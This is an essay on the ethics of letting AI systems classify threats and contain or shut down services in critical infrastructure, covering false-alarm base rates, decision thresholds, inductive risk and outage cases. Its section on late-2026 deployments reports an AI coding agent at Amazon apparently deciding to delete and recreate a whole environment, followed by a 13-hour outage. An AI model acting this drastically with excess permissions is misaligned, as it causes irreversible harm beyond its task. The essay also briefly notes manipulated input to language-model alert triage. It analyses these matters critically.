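# The ethics of letting AI make high-consequence cybersecurity decisions in critical infrastructure

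## What AI security systems decide in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would endanger public safety or the economy, such as power, water, fuel, hospitals and core internet services. The organisations that run these systems now defend them against computer attack partly with software that can judge whether network activity is hostile and respond by cutting off a machine, locking an account or restarting a controller. People still make most of the larger decisions. How much authority to give the software, and for which actions, is an ethical question as well as an engineering one, because the people who lose water or power after a bad decision are seldom the ones who made it.

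Governments define critical infrastructure by listing sectors. The British list has 13, including finance, emergency services, civil nuclear and chemical sites, according to researchers and engineers writing for BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. Henschke (2022), in *Cybersecurity, Critical Infrastructure, and Ethics*, prefers a definition based on function. Under this definition, infrastructure is a shared means to many ends, and it is critical when those ends are essential. Computer networks then count both as infrastructure in their own right and because other infrastructure now depends on them.

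### Why a waterworks is not an office

Information technology (IT) covers office computing, such as email, payroll and customer records. Operational technology (OT) covers the computers that monitor and control physical processes. NIST, the US standards institute, counts industrial controls, building automation and transport systems as OT, and notes that all critical infrastructures contain it.

Security specialists usually want a system to keep information from people who have no right to it (confidentiality), keep that information correct (integrity) and work when someone needs it (availability). A bank's office network that leaks customer records has failed badly even if it never stops running. In operational technology (OT), by contrast, availability is typically the highest priority, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), which summarise NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology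 (OT) Security* by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues. This is because a tank goes on draining and a boiler goes on heating even when the computer monitoring them stops, while data such as a pump's speed is of little interest to most thieves. Disconnecting a suspect machine before investigating, as office security teams tend to do, can therefore disrupt a waterworks roughly as much as an attacker hoped to.

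The right response also depends on what the plant is doing. The BCS group give the example of a nuclear power station. While it generates electricity, its steady operation yields plenty of data on normal behaviour, which helps software avoid false alarms. During a planned outage, engineers install upgrades, and the chance of letting something harmful in goes up.

### One night at a water utility

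A hypothetical water utility supplies a town of 200,000. At 2:10 a.m., someone uses a contractor's account to log in to an engineering workstation at the treatment works and starts sending new settings to the controller that doses chlorine. Monitoring software raises an alert because the account has never been active at night and the settings are outside the usual range. This step is called detection, and it establishes only that something is unusual.

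The next step is threat classification, in which the system decides whether the activity is an attack and how serious it is. The apparent contractor may be an intruder with a stolen password, or a real contractor whom the night shift called to deal with a faulty sensor. Classifying a legitimate repair as an attack is a false positive, while missing a real attack is a false negative and may leave the town with unsafe drinking water.

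If the system judges the activity to be an attack, the next decision is how to contain it, which means limiting the attack by isolating machines, blocking traffic, revoking accounts or resetting hosts (the individual computers on a network). In this case, the obvious steps are to lock the account and disconnect the workstation from the network. If the bad settings have already reached the controller, neither step helps much, and the decision is whether to shut down, which means stopping a whole service or physical process to prevent worse harm. Shutdown requires a safe state, a condition in which a system can be left without endangering anyone. The waterworks has one only until the reservoir runs out, perhaps after ten hours, when its customers, including the hospital, lose their water supply.

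Recovery takes longer than any earlier step. Engineers rebuild the workstation, compare the controller's settings with a clean copy, test the water and restart the plant.

In a large company the alert would go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its networks and responds to alerts, but in OT it may well go to someone with another job. The BCS group point out that security roles are fairly new in OT and that employers often add them to an existing workload, so a new security tool can distract the person whose main task is to keep the plant safe.

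### The ladder of actions

Some responses do far more harm than others if the alarm was false. The table lists them for the same invented utility, from mildest to most severe.

| Action | What it does | Cost if the contractor was genuine | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notifies an analyst or the plant operator | A few minutes of attention | Nothing to undo |
| Throttle | Slows traffic from the workstation | Real commands arrive late | Lift the limit, in seconds |
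| Isolate one host | Cuts the workstation off the network | The repair stops, and any screens it feeds go blank | Reconnect it after a check |
| Revoke accounts | Locks this login, or every contractor's | Staff cannot reach systems they need | Issue new credentials, in minutes or hours |
| Reset a process | Restarts the dosing controller on stored settings | Dosing pauses, and under-treated water may pass | The restart is quick, but the water has gone |
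| Stop the service | Closes the works | The town loses its supply once the reservoir empties | Test, refill and restart, over hours or days |

This order is approximate, because isolating a single host can do more damage than revoking fifty accounts if that host is the only one showing operators the state of the plant. Reversing an action also may not reverse its effects. An administrator can restore a locked account in a minute, but that doesn't undo the effects of the operator being unable to use it during that minute.

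*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) scores a system partly on the time between its action becoming visible to the people responsible and becoming irreversible. The score is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if they are hours or more apart. Closing the works scores higher than resetting the controller, although it seems more drastic, because the reservoir gives people ten hours to discover the mistake before anyone runs out of water, while a bad dose leaves the works with the water. How serious an action is and how quickly it becomes irreversible are separate questions, and a rule for delegating decisions to software has to deal with both.

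Limiting the AI to sending alerts is not automatically safe either. If the 2:10 login is an attack and nobody reads the alert until six, the poisoning goes ahead.

### Approval, supervision and fully automatic action

Operators want automation because attacks can move faster than people can respond, and software can continuously monitor thousands of machines at once. They also hope it will free scarce staff for other work.

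How much control operators give up depends on the arrangement. Under human approval, the system proposes an action, such as isolating a workstation, and waits for a person to agree. Under human supervision, it isolates the workstation by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the step. When the system is fully automatic, no one approves or supervises the action. The BCS group asks organisations to settle in advance whether the operator makes the final decision or supervises with the power to intervene. This matters because if nobody is awake to intervene, a supervised system is in practice fully automatic.

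One utility can sensibly use all three levels of automation. The BCS group treats the level as a property of a task, and would break a system into parts and assess each separately. Under this approach, the software might throttle traffic without asking and isolate an office laptop under supervision, but need human approval before acting on the dosing controller.

Official advice leans towards keeping people involved. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies, including the NSA, issued joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (NSA, 2025). It warns that models can drift over time until they no longer match how the plant runs, and that AI can bypass safety procedures. Its closing part stresses human-in-the-loop decisions and failsafe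 mechanisms, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

### Four kinds of decision-maker

"AI" covers several quite different things in this field, and some automatic defence involves no AI at all.

The simplest automated decisions come from a playbook, a prepared sequence of response steps that runs when a given kind of alert appears. Someone wrote the steps in advance, so in a sense that person made the decision and the software carries it out. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on individual computers that detects malicious behaviour and can block it automatically. Its owners can also choose the response in advance. *Automating Cybersecurity Defenses*, a trade-press notice, describes an endpoint product for operational technology (OT) from Nozomi Networks with three modes. One only detects threats, one quarantines malicious files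 for examination, and one deletes them immediately. Customers choose a mode according to their tolerance for risk. Nozomi calls this the first product to automate threat response in operational environments, though it acts on files, not on physical equipment such as pumps.

A trained classifier learns from data what to treat as suspicious. The BCS group mention two common methods. K-means sorts activity into clusters, so that anything far from every cluster stands out. A random forest trains many decision trees on examples and combines their answers. Either way, the output is a label or a score, say 0.93 for the 2:10 login, and a playbook or a person decides how to respond. Commercial OT security tools are beginning to use such methods, and plant owners treat them with considerable caution. Their regulators expect a safety case, a documented argument, backed by rigorous testing, that the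 risks are tolerable, and it is hard to write one for software whose effects nobody can fully predict. It is much easier to write one for a decision tree that works offline on a copy of the plant's data than for a model that learns while connected to the live system.

Reinforcement-learning agents choose actions as well as labels. They practise in a simulated network and learn by trial and error which moves earn the highest reward, such as a reward for keeping intruders out while services stay up. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a roadmap from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, focused on this approach. It found no autonomous cyber defence agents in operational use, meaning software that chooses and carries out defensive actions without a person approving each one. Researchers had worked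 far more on detecting attacks than on responding to them, and the agents they had built dealt with fewer variables than the programs that play Go or Atari games. The roadmap recommended agents that people could observe, audit and redirect or switch off. It also recommended official thresholds that would match an agent's authority to the risk of its decisions, much like the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

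Attention has since widened to include language-model agents, which connect a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to security tools. At the utility, such an agent could read the alert, search for a work order in the contractor's name, query the logs, and then propose a step or take it. The agent is flexible because nobody has to script its steps beforehand, but this also makes the permissions people give it the main limit on what it can do.

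### What they may do in late 2026

The roadmap's 2023 finding no longer holds for office IT. In July, SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) announced a generally available AI agent that, according to the vendor, contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high. These actions belong to the middle of the ladder. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) likewise write in *SecODD* that SOCs are beginning to delegate detection, triage and containment to agents. They take up the comparison with cars and propose authorising an agent only within a defined scope, where people can interrupt it, reverse its actions and reconstruct its reasons from logs. This is a proposal, not a regulator's rule, and they illustrate it with two kinds of failure. Research on more ambitious agents continues at KTH in Stockholm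 and elsewhere.

Automation is less advanced in OT. None of the products above stops a pump or trips a generator, and the BCS group report that people in the field often regard full automation there as unattainable. Less is public about government systems. Nayak and colleagues write that every publicly disclosed government defensive system they located detects and alerts, while an analyst retains authority over each action. This evidence is limited because it is a single sentence in a paper about weapons, with three examples and no description of the search, and classified systems would not appear in it anyway. Still, they had to invent a defensive AI that acted on its own to test their scoring.

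As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI security agent wrongly stopping an essential service. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few have had the power to stop a service and operators have little reason to publicize such a mistake. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that a misconfigured AI system will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028.

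The closest recorded case comes from software maintenance. In December 2025, an AI coding agent assigned to change a system at Amazon's cloud business decided to delete and recreate the whole environment, and a 13-hour outage followed, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, which relays the *Financial Times*. Amazon disputes this framing. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the interruption affected one cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions. Both accounts can be true, because a person gave the tool too much authority and the tool used it. No essential service stopped, but the same combination of excessive permissions and a drastic choice would be worrying at a water utility.

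The outages of November 2026 are a poorer guide to what AI security systems decide, although some officials blamed AI at the time. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security secretary, told Fox News he believed superintelligence was behind them. The largest outage halted flights across the United States on 13 November, when instability spread through 17 of the country's 22 en route air traffic control centres. The transportation secretary announced the stop. The network contractor has since traced the fault to two types of router that could not work together, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blames a badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre line, according to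 MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The FAA was rolling out a new AI system, but Ortutay and Funk (2026) report in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that it only sends recommendations to people and that officials deny any link to the outage.

AI did play a part in the bank failures of the same week and in the loss of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked both to botched patches. AI tools had been finding software flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. People seem to have approved those repairs, though it is unclear how much the tools' advice influenced them. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the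 systems it touches". If he is right, human approval did little good.

### Where the ethical question begins

Technical risk usually means the chance that a system fails multiplied by the harm the failure would cause. An engineer can lower it with better data or a spare pump. Ethical risk concerns who bears that harm, whether they agreed to bear it, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether someone can justify having imposed it. Low technical risk does not rule out ethical risk. A classifier with one false alarm in ten thousand may be excellent engineering and still put the whole burden of that alarm on a dialysis ward.

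A software fault can harm people far removed from it. In November 2026, an automatic system at Phantasialand, a German theme park, pumped too much chlorine into a hotel pool. The alarm was meant to go out by email, but Microsoft's services were down. Fifteen guests were injured and four needed hospital treatment, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*. Neither an AI nor a security team made any decision here; Microsoft blamed a latent defect in a July update. But the swimmers had no say in how the park routed its alarms or how Microsoft tested its updates.

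The townspeople's lack of consent to a false shutdown does not by itself mean that software should hold back, because they have not consented to poisoned water either. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, defending the rush of patches, told Forlini it was like closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The comparison is only partly fair, because it assumes that someone has seen the crack. At 2:10 in the morning, the utility has only a score of 0.93, and no one has answered the phone to confirm the danger.

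The lack of consent obliges the operator to justify its actions. Henschke distinguishes reasons that justify an action from reasons that explain it, and proposes testing a choice by, among other things, the harm it does, the rights it affects, whether it is reversible and whether it could be defended publicly. "The classifier returned 0.93" explains why the works closed. To justify the closure, someone at the utility would have to tell the town why 0.93 was enough, who had set the threshold, and what they had expected to happen at the hospital in the eleventh hour of the closure.

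## Threat classification and the cost of being wrong

A classifier that scores activity between 0 and 1 needs a threshold above which the system treats the activity as an attack. The 2:10 login scored 0.93, so the water utility's system would treat it as an attack if the threshold were 0.90 and as a repair if it were 0.95. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but disturbs more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. Somebody therefore has to decide how many wrongful disconnections are acceptable for each intruder caught, and this is a moral decision even if an engineer makes it by leaving the default setting alone.

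### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a network produces one million events a day, ten of them malicious, and its classifier detects 99% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless events. The classifier misses an attack roughly once every ten days. Even with these low error rates, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones on an average day, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

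The cause is the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, which people tend to ignore. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

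Axelsson then worked through a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share would drop only to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters much more. In the earlier million-event example, perfect detection would catch one more attack every ten days but still leave 99% of alarms false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would make about half of the alarms real.

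If every alarm triggers isolation, the organisation wrongly disconnects a machine 1,000 times a day. On a network of 5,000 machines, each would lose its connection every five days if the alarms were spread evenly. If a technician needs 15 minutes to check and reconnect each machine, the work takes 250 hours a day, which would require about 31 full-time staff. In practice the alarms would probably not be spread evenly, because busy servers produce more events and so more false alarms. These are also the machines that most people depend on.

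Sending the alarms to a person avoids the disconnections but takes up their attention. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and other plants. He concluded that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. When 99% of alarms are false, a real one may get no more attention than the rest.

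Real networks can be worse than the example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that the SOC of a US supercomputing centre collected between 2018 and 2022. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The rest were not all false alarms, since at least 27% of all alerts were real but failed attempts. These figures come from a single research centre with an unusually open network. Despite this volume, the centre's network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. Changing the alert threshold does not help with an attack that leaves no trace in the data.

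### Approved work that looks like an attack

At the supercomputing centre, 49% of alerts were what security staff call benign triggers. The detection rule matched the pattern it was meant to match, but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, a rule might detect an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it.

Approved maintenance in critical infrastructure can look like an attack. An engineer upgrading a plant may log in at an odd hour with a powerful account, install unfamiliar software and change a controller's settings. An intruder may do the same things in the same order. Monitoring software that flags the engineer's login as unusual is correct, but classifying the login as hostile would be a mistake, and a more sensitive detector would make that mistake more often.

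A work order or a phone call usually distinguishes legitimate maintenance from an intrusion, so it helps to connect the classifier to the maintenance schedule. But software that allows all activity during a scheduled upgrade also allows an intruder's. False alarms may also be especially harmful during an upgrade, because disconnecting an engineer halfway through can leave a controller with a mix of old and new settings.

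### When acting is justified

Suppose the probability that an alarm is real is p. Acting on a real attack prevents harm M, and acting on a false one causes harm F. If the operator acts, the expected harm from a mistake is (1 − p) × F. If the operator holds back, it is p × M. Acting is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the rule is to act when

**p > F / (F + M).**

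If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, the operator should act when an attack is more likely than not. If a missed attack is nine times as harmful, a 10% chance of an attack is enough. Both thresholds come from choosing the action with the greater expected value, which Jeffrey (1956) calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Similarly, *Towards a General Framework to Embed Advanced Machine Learning in Process Control* (2021) treats a threshold for intervening in an industrial process as a way to minimise expected loss.

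M is the harm that the action prevents, which can be much less than the harm the attack does. For example, once bad settings have reached the chlorine controller, disconnecting the workstation prevents little harm, so M is small and the threshold is high, however dangerous the attack is.

These figures are invented, and a real organisation would have to justify its own. A false alarm on an office laptop wastes two hours of work and requires a technician's visit, while stopping a real attack there protects several colleagues' machines. Isolating a hospital's laboratory server stops blood results from reaching the wards for a few hours, and the hospital puts the cost of the delayed treatment at £200,000. Stopping a real attack on the server saves £300,000.

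| Machine | F | M | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | £100 | £4,900 | 2% |
| Laboratory server | £200,000 | £300,000 | 40% |
| Laboratory server, with a tested way to phone results through | £20,000 | £300,000 | about 6% |

An alarm from the million-event network has a p of about 1% on its own, which doesn't justify isolating even the laptop. Further evidence would have to slightly more than double the odds of an attack to justify isolating the laptop, and multiply them by about 67 to justify isolating the server. The last row shows that a hospital can also lower the threshold by making mistakes less harmful. With a tested backup for delivering results, it can act against attackers much sooner.

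The rule compares only two options, but waiting is often a third. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies. At the utility, a ten-minute call to the contractor's employer may change p a great deal. Whether it is safe to wait that long depends on how quickly the chlorine reaches the water supply.

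A more serious objection is that the rule adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. In the hospital example, patients bear most of F, while much of M may be repair costs that the hospital or its insurer would pay. Some people would refuse to weigh a delayed transfusion against any repair bill. They could still use the rule to compare harms to patients, since a successful attack would also delay treatment. But they would have to decide to leave the repair bill out of M, because the formula doesn't specify which harms to count.

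### What a score of 0.93 means

The rule requires a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. If a classifier is calibrated, about 93% of the events it scores at 0.93 turn out to be attacks. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) tested the effect of calibration on a related problem, predicting whether a power grid will remain stable. A cost-based threshold reduced risk when combined with a calibrated classifier, but risk remained high when the scores were uncalibrated, especially if one kind of error was far more harmful than the other, as is often the case in critical infrastructure.

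Poor calibration often arises because attacks are more common in the training data than on the live network. Suppose developers train the utility's classifier on a sample of all network events, chosen so that half are attacks. A score of 0.93 then means the evidence favours an attack by about 13 to 1. On a live network where only ten events in a million are malicious, the real probability of an attack is about 1 in 7,500. Now suppose they train it only on night-time changes to dosing controllers, again with half of them attacks. If one such change in twenty is hostile on the live network, the same score means the probability of an attack is about 41%. An operator who sees only "0.93" cannot tell which probability applies.

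Small tests also provide little evidence that false alarms will be rare. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for language models that includes 135 alerts to sort into real and false. It is useful for comparing models, but even a perfect score could not establish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or lower. At the usual 95% confidence level, that would take about 3,000 harmless alerts in a row without a mistake. On a network with a million events a day, the difference between 0.1% and 1% is 9,000 false alarms a day.

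### Which error developers choose to avoid

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a language-model agent that closes harmless alerts in a large company's SOC. The developers consider a missed threat worse than a false alarm, because a missed threat may leave an intrusion under way, while a false alarm "merely stays in the human queue". They therefore require the agent to escalate every real threat in the examples it learns from, and only then to close as many false alarms as it can.

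In terms of the rule, they treat M as infinitely larger than F. This is reasonable while F is a few minutes of an analyst's time. If an operator connected the same agent to a tool that isolates machines, F could mean leaving a ward without blood results, and the requirement would no longer make sense. The requirement also didn't guarantee safety on new data. In later tests, the agent still caught every threat in three of four scenarios, but only 81% in the fourth.

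Without such a requirement, agents may tend towards the other error, dismissing real attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and had a language model investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. They tried five common ways of organising the investigation, and every one dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The agents often took an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to review its own decision made matters worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

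Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and it missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. The underlying model dates from April 2025, so the miss rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Whichever model is used, someone still has to choose how much evidence a dismissal needs.

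The new system's false alarms would also be a bigger problem where attacks are rarer. The published figures imply that it wrongly escalated about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or a little over 1%, in a test where 18% of alerts were related to attacks. At the supercomputing centre, only 0.01% of alerts are related to attacks. The same performance on 100,000 alerts there would send analysts about ten that were related to attacks and nearly 1,200 that were not.

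### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science had a version of this dispute long before anyone built a security classifier. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot keep ethics out of their work, even when they are only deciding what the evidence shows. His argument runs as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
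2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would want more certainty about the drug. If the hypothesis is "this login is an attack", the fourth premise becomes the threshold rule, where F and M measure how bad each of the two mistakes is. The chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis later became known as inductive risk.

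Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decisions to others. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine and finds it probably free of live virus. A doctor may need more certainty before injecting a child than a vet needs before injecting a pet monkey. The laboratory can't serve both well by simply "accepting" that the batch is safe, but if it reports a probability, each can decide according to what is at stake.

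Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that the objection was weighty and that his view needed a better theory of probability than anyone had.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) makes a stronger case against Jeffrey by looking at choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes liver cancer in rats. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last round, seven experts disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline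 slide harmless makes dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous. Regulators who later read the results can't correct for this, because they never see the borderline slides.

Security classifiers depend on similar judgements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' labels in their data reflect only one company's tolerance for risk. The probabilities reported by a model trained on these labels reflect that tolerance too. Before analysts label any alerts, someone writes the rules that determine which events raise one. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching general characteristics, which people believe catch more attacks, significantly increase analysts' workload. Anyone who writes a broad rule accepts more false alarms to try to miss fewer attacks.

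Douglas thinks that values help decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting something to be true is a bad reason to believe it. Values matter little when the uncertainty is tiny or a mistake would affect nobody. So a hospital may demand more proof before it isolates the laboratory server, but it should not lower its estimate of p because an attack would be inconvenient.

Jeffrey's reply is still useful as design advice. A probability of 20% justifies isolating the laptop in the table but leaving the laboratory server alone during the day, just as the same test result can justify vaccinating the monkey but not the child. So it makes sense for a classifier to report a calibrated probability and for each operator to set thresholds for its own machines. But the reply can't be used to defend a system that also acts, because Jeffrey's own criterion can't be used to choose an action until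 somebody has put a value on the outcomes, as researchers at KTH did with the cost table for their defensive agent. A vendor whose product isolates machines at 0.90 by default has made a value judgement about laptops and hospital servers it has never seen.

### When the alarm is part of the attack

Jeffrey also considered a more cautious method, minimax, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought it too pessimistic as a general rule, because it treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much harm as possible. He conceded that extreme caution is sometimes right, but did not explain when.

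Attackers can plant misleading evidence to make a network's defenders cut off their own service. In 2000, Axelsson expected attacks on detection systems themselves to become more common, and *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) lists manipulated input as a risk of using language models to sort alerts.

This creates two problems for the threshold rule. Past data may no longer give the right value of p, because a pattern that used to indicate a break-in is weaker evidence once attackers have a reason to imitate it. Planting false evidence is also itself hostile, so the classifier may be right that an attack is under way even though isolation is what the attacker wants. M is then negative, and greater confidence that there is an attack makes acting worse. It is more sensible to require independent confirmation before any action whose side effects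 would suit an attacker, and to require more of it the more people depend on the service, than to follow strict minimax, because an operator who fears every trick would never disconnect anything.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries web traffic for many other companies and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to have come from a person rather than an automated program. Customers decide which scores to block, which is close to the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted.

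The model uses a file listing the features it should consider, which Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes. According to Cloudflare's (2025) account of the outage, its engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the 200-feature limit of the software that loads it. Cloudflare puts the first failures at 11:20 in the text of its account and at 11:28 in its timeline.

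The oversized file affected customers differently depending on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests along, they used. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older one kept passing traffic but gave every request a score of zero. Customers with rules for blocking bots would have turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors, while those whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

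The model did not misclassify any requests. On the newer proxy, the software failed before the model could score the request. On the older one, the zero meant that no proper score existed, but customers' rules treated it as a real score. The case is therefore poor evidence about how accurately AI classifies traffic, but it shows that a system can produce false positives on a huge scale even when its classifier makes no mistakes. Tests of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The designers of such a system also have to decide whether to let all unscored requests through, which admits bots, or block them all, which shuts out people.

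Cloudflare's staff also made a false positive when they first suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic. Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reported the chief executive's admission that this was wrong. The suspicion was understandable because the network kept recovering and failing again, which internal faults rarely cause. This happened because only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each new file might be good or bad. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and a recent series of very large attacks made another one seem more likely.

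An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and people began investigating a minute later. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by routing two important services around the failing software. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was responsible. They stopped the system from producing new files at 14:24 and sent out a good one at 14:30, which restored most traffic. Everything was working again at 17:06. Cloudflare doesn't say how long the mistaken suspicion delayed the recovery.

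Meanwhile, Cloudflare's customers had to weigh staying offline against running without its bot filtering. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the company's own monitoring of internet services, found that from about 11:48 some organisations restored their sites by redirecting visitors straight to their own servers. Some returned to Cloudflare within hours of the repair, while others stayed away for a day or longer. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations that had bypassed Cloudflare, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

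## Containment and the people it cuts off

The organisations that bypassed Cloudflare gave up some protection to get their service back. Containment usually involves the opposite choice, with an operator giving up some service to limit an attack. Morally, this means accepting harm, often on other people's behalf, to prevent greater harm.

Three tests help to judge whether a containment step is justified. The step is necessary if no gentler action would do. It is proportionate if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes. Its harm is fairly distributed if the people who lose service could not reasonably ask others to bear the loss instead. The law of self-defence also uses the first two tests, but there most of the harm falls on the attacker. Distribution matters much more when a hospital isolates a server, because most of the harm falls on its patients.

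In *Cybersecurity of Critical Infrastructure*, Viganò, Loi and Yaghmaei (2020) reviewed the literature on national cybersecurity and found that most of it focused on a single value, such as security or privacy. They warned that security measures can discriminate by affecting who gets access to resources and services. The threshold rule for acting on an alarm does not prevent this, because it does not depend on who suffers the harm.

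### A ransomware alert in a hospital

Attackers use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files and then demand payment for the key. Suppose that at 3 a.m. a hospital's monitoring software detects a program encrypting files on a computer in the finance office. The program may be ransomware or a new backup tool that encrypts whatever it copies. If it is ransomware and spreads through the whole network, patients will wait a combined 10,000 extra hours for care.

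The hospital can wait, isolate the one computer, cut off the imaging department and laboratories (which share its part of the network), or disconnect everything. The table gives invented figures for each choice. The last two columns add the delay from the action itself to the expected delay from ransomware that spreads anyway.

| Action | Chance that real ransomware still spreads | Delay from the action (patient-hours) | Expected total if an attack is 60% likely | Expected total if 10% likely |
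|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100% | 0 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Isolate one computer | 50% | 5 | 3,005 | 505 |
| Cut off imaging and laboratories | 10% | 600 | 1,200 | 700 |
| Disconnect everything | 1% | 3,000 | 3,060 | 3,010 |

When an attack is 60% likely, disconnecting everything is much better than waiting, so it seems proportionate. But it fails the necessity test, because cutting off only imaging and the laboratories is less drastic and leaves patients better off. An operator who compares a drastic action only with doing nothing will approve too many drastic actions. When an attack is 10% likely, disconnecting everything is three times as harmful as waiting, and isolating the one computer is best. At about 15%, cutting off imaging and the laboratories becomes the better choice.

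The necessity test is hard to apply because gentler actions usually protect less. If the ransomware is real, isolating one computer leaves a 50% chance that it spreads. Whether that is enough depends on how much risk the hospital will accept.

The totals also don't show who waits. The 600 hours could be 600 outpatients each waiting an extra hour for a blood test, or 12 cancer patients each waiting an extra 50 hours for a scan. In the second case, the hospital might prefer to cut off a different group of machines, even if that caused 700 hours of delay spread thinly over outpatients. Many people would think this fairer, although the total is slightly worse.

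A real attack can cause losses well beyond the infected sites. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) examines ransomware that hit English health services in May 2017. It infected 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health care. Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption because they took preventive action or shared systems with infected trusts. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. The paper reports no difference in deaths in emergency departments, though it describes mortality as a crude measure of harm. Because it compares infected trusts with uninfected ones, its results can't show how precautions affected patients at the other 46.

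### Causing harm and allowing it

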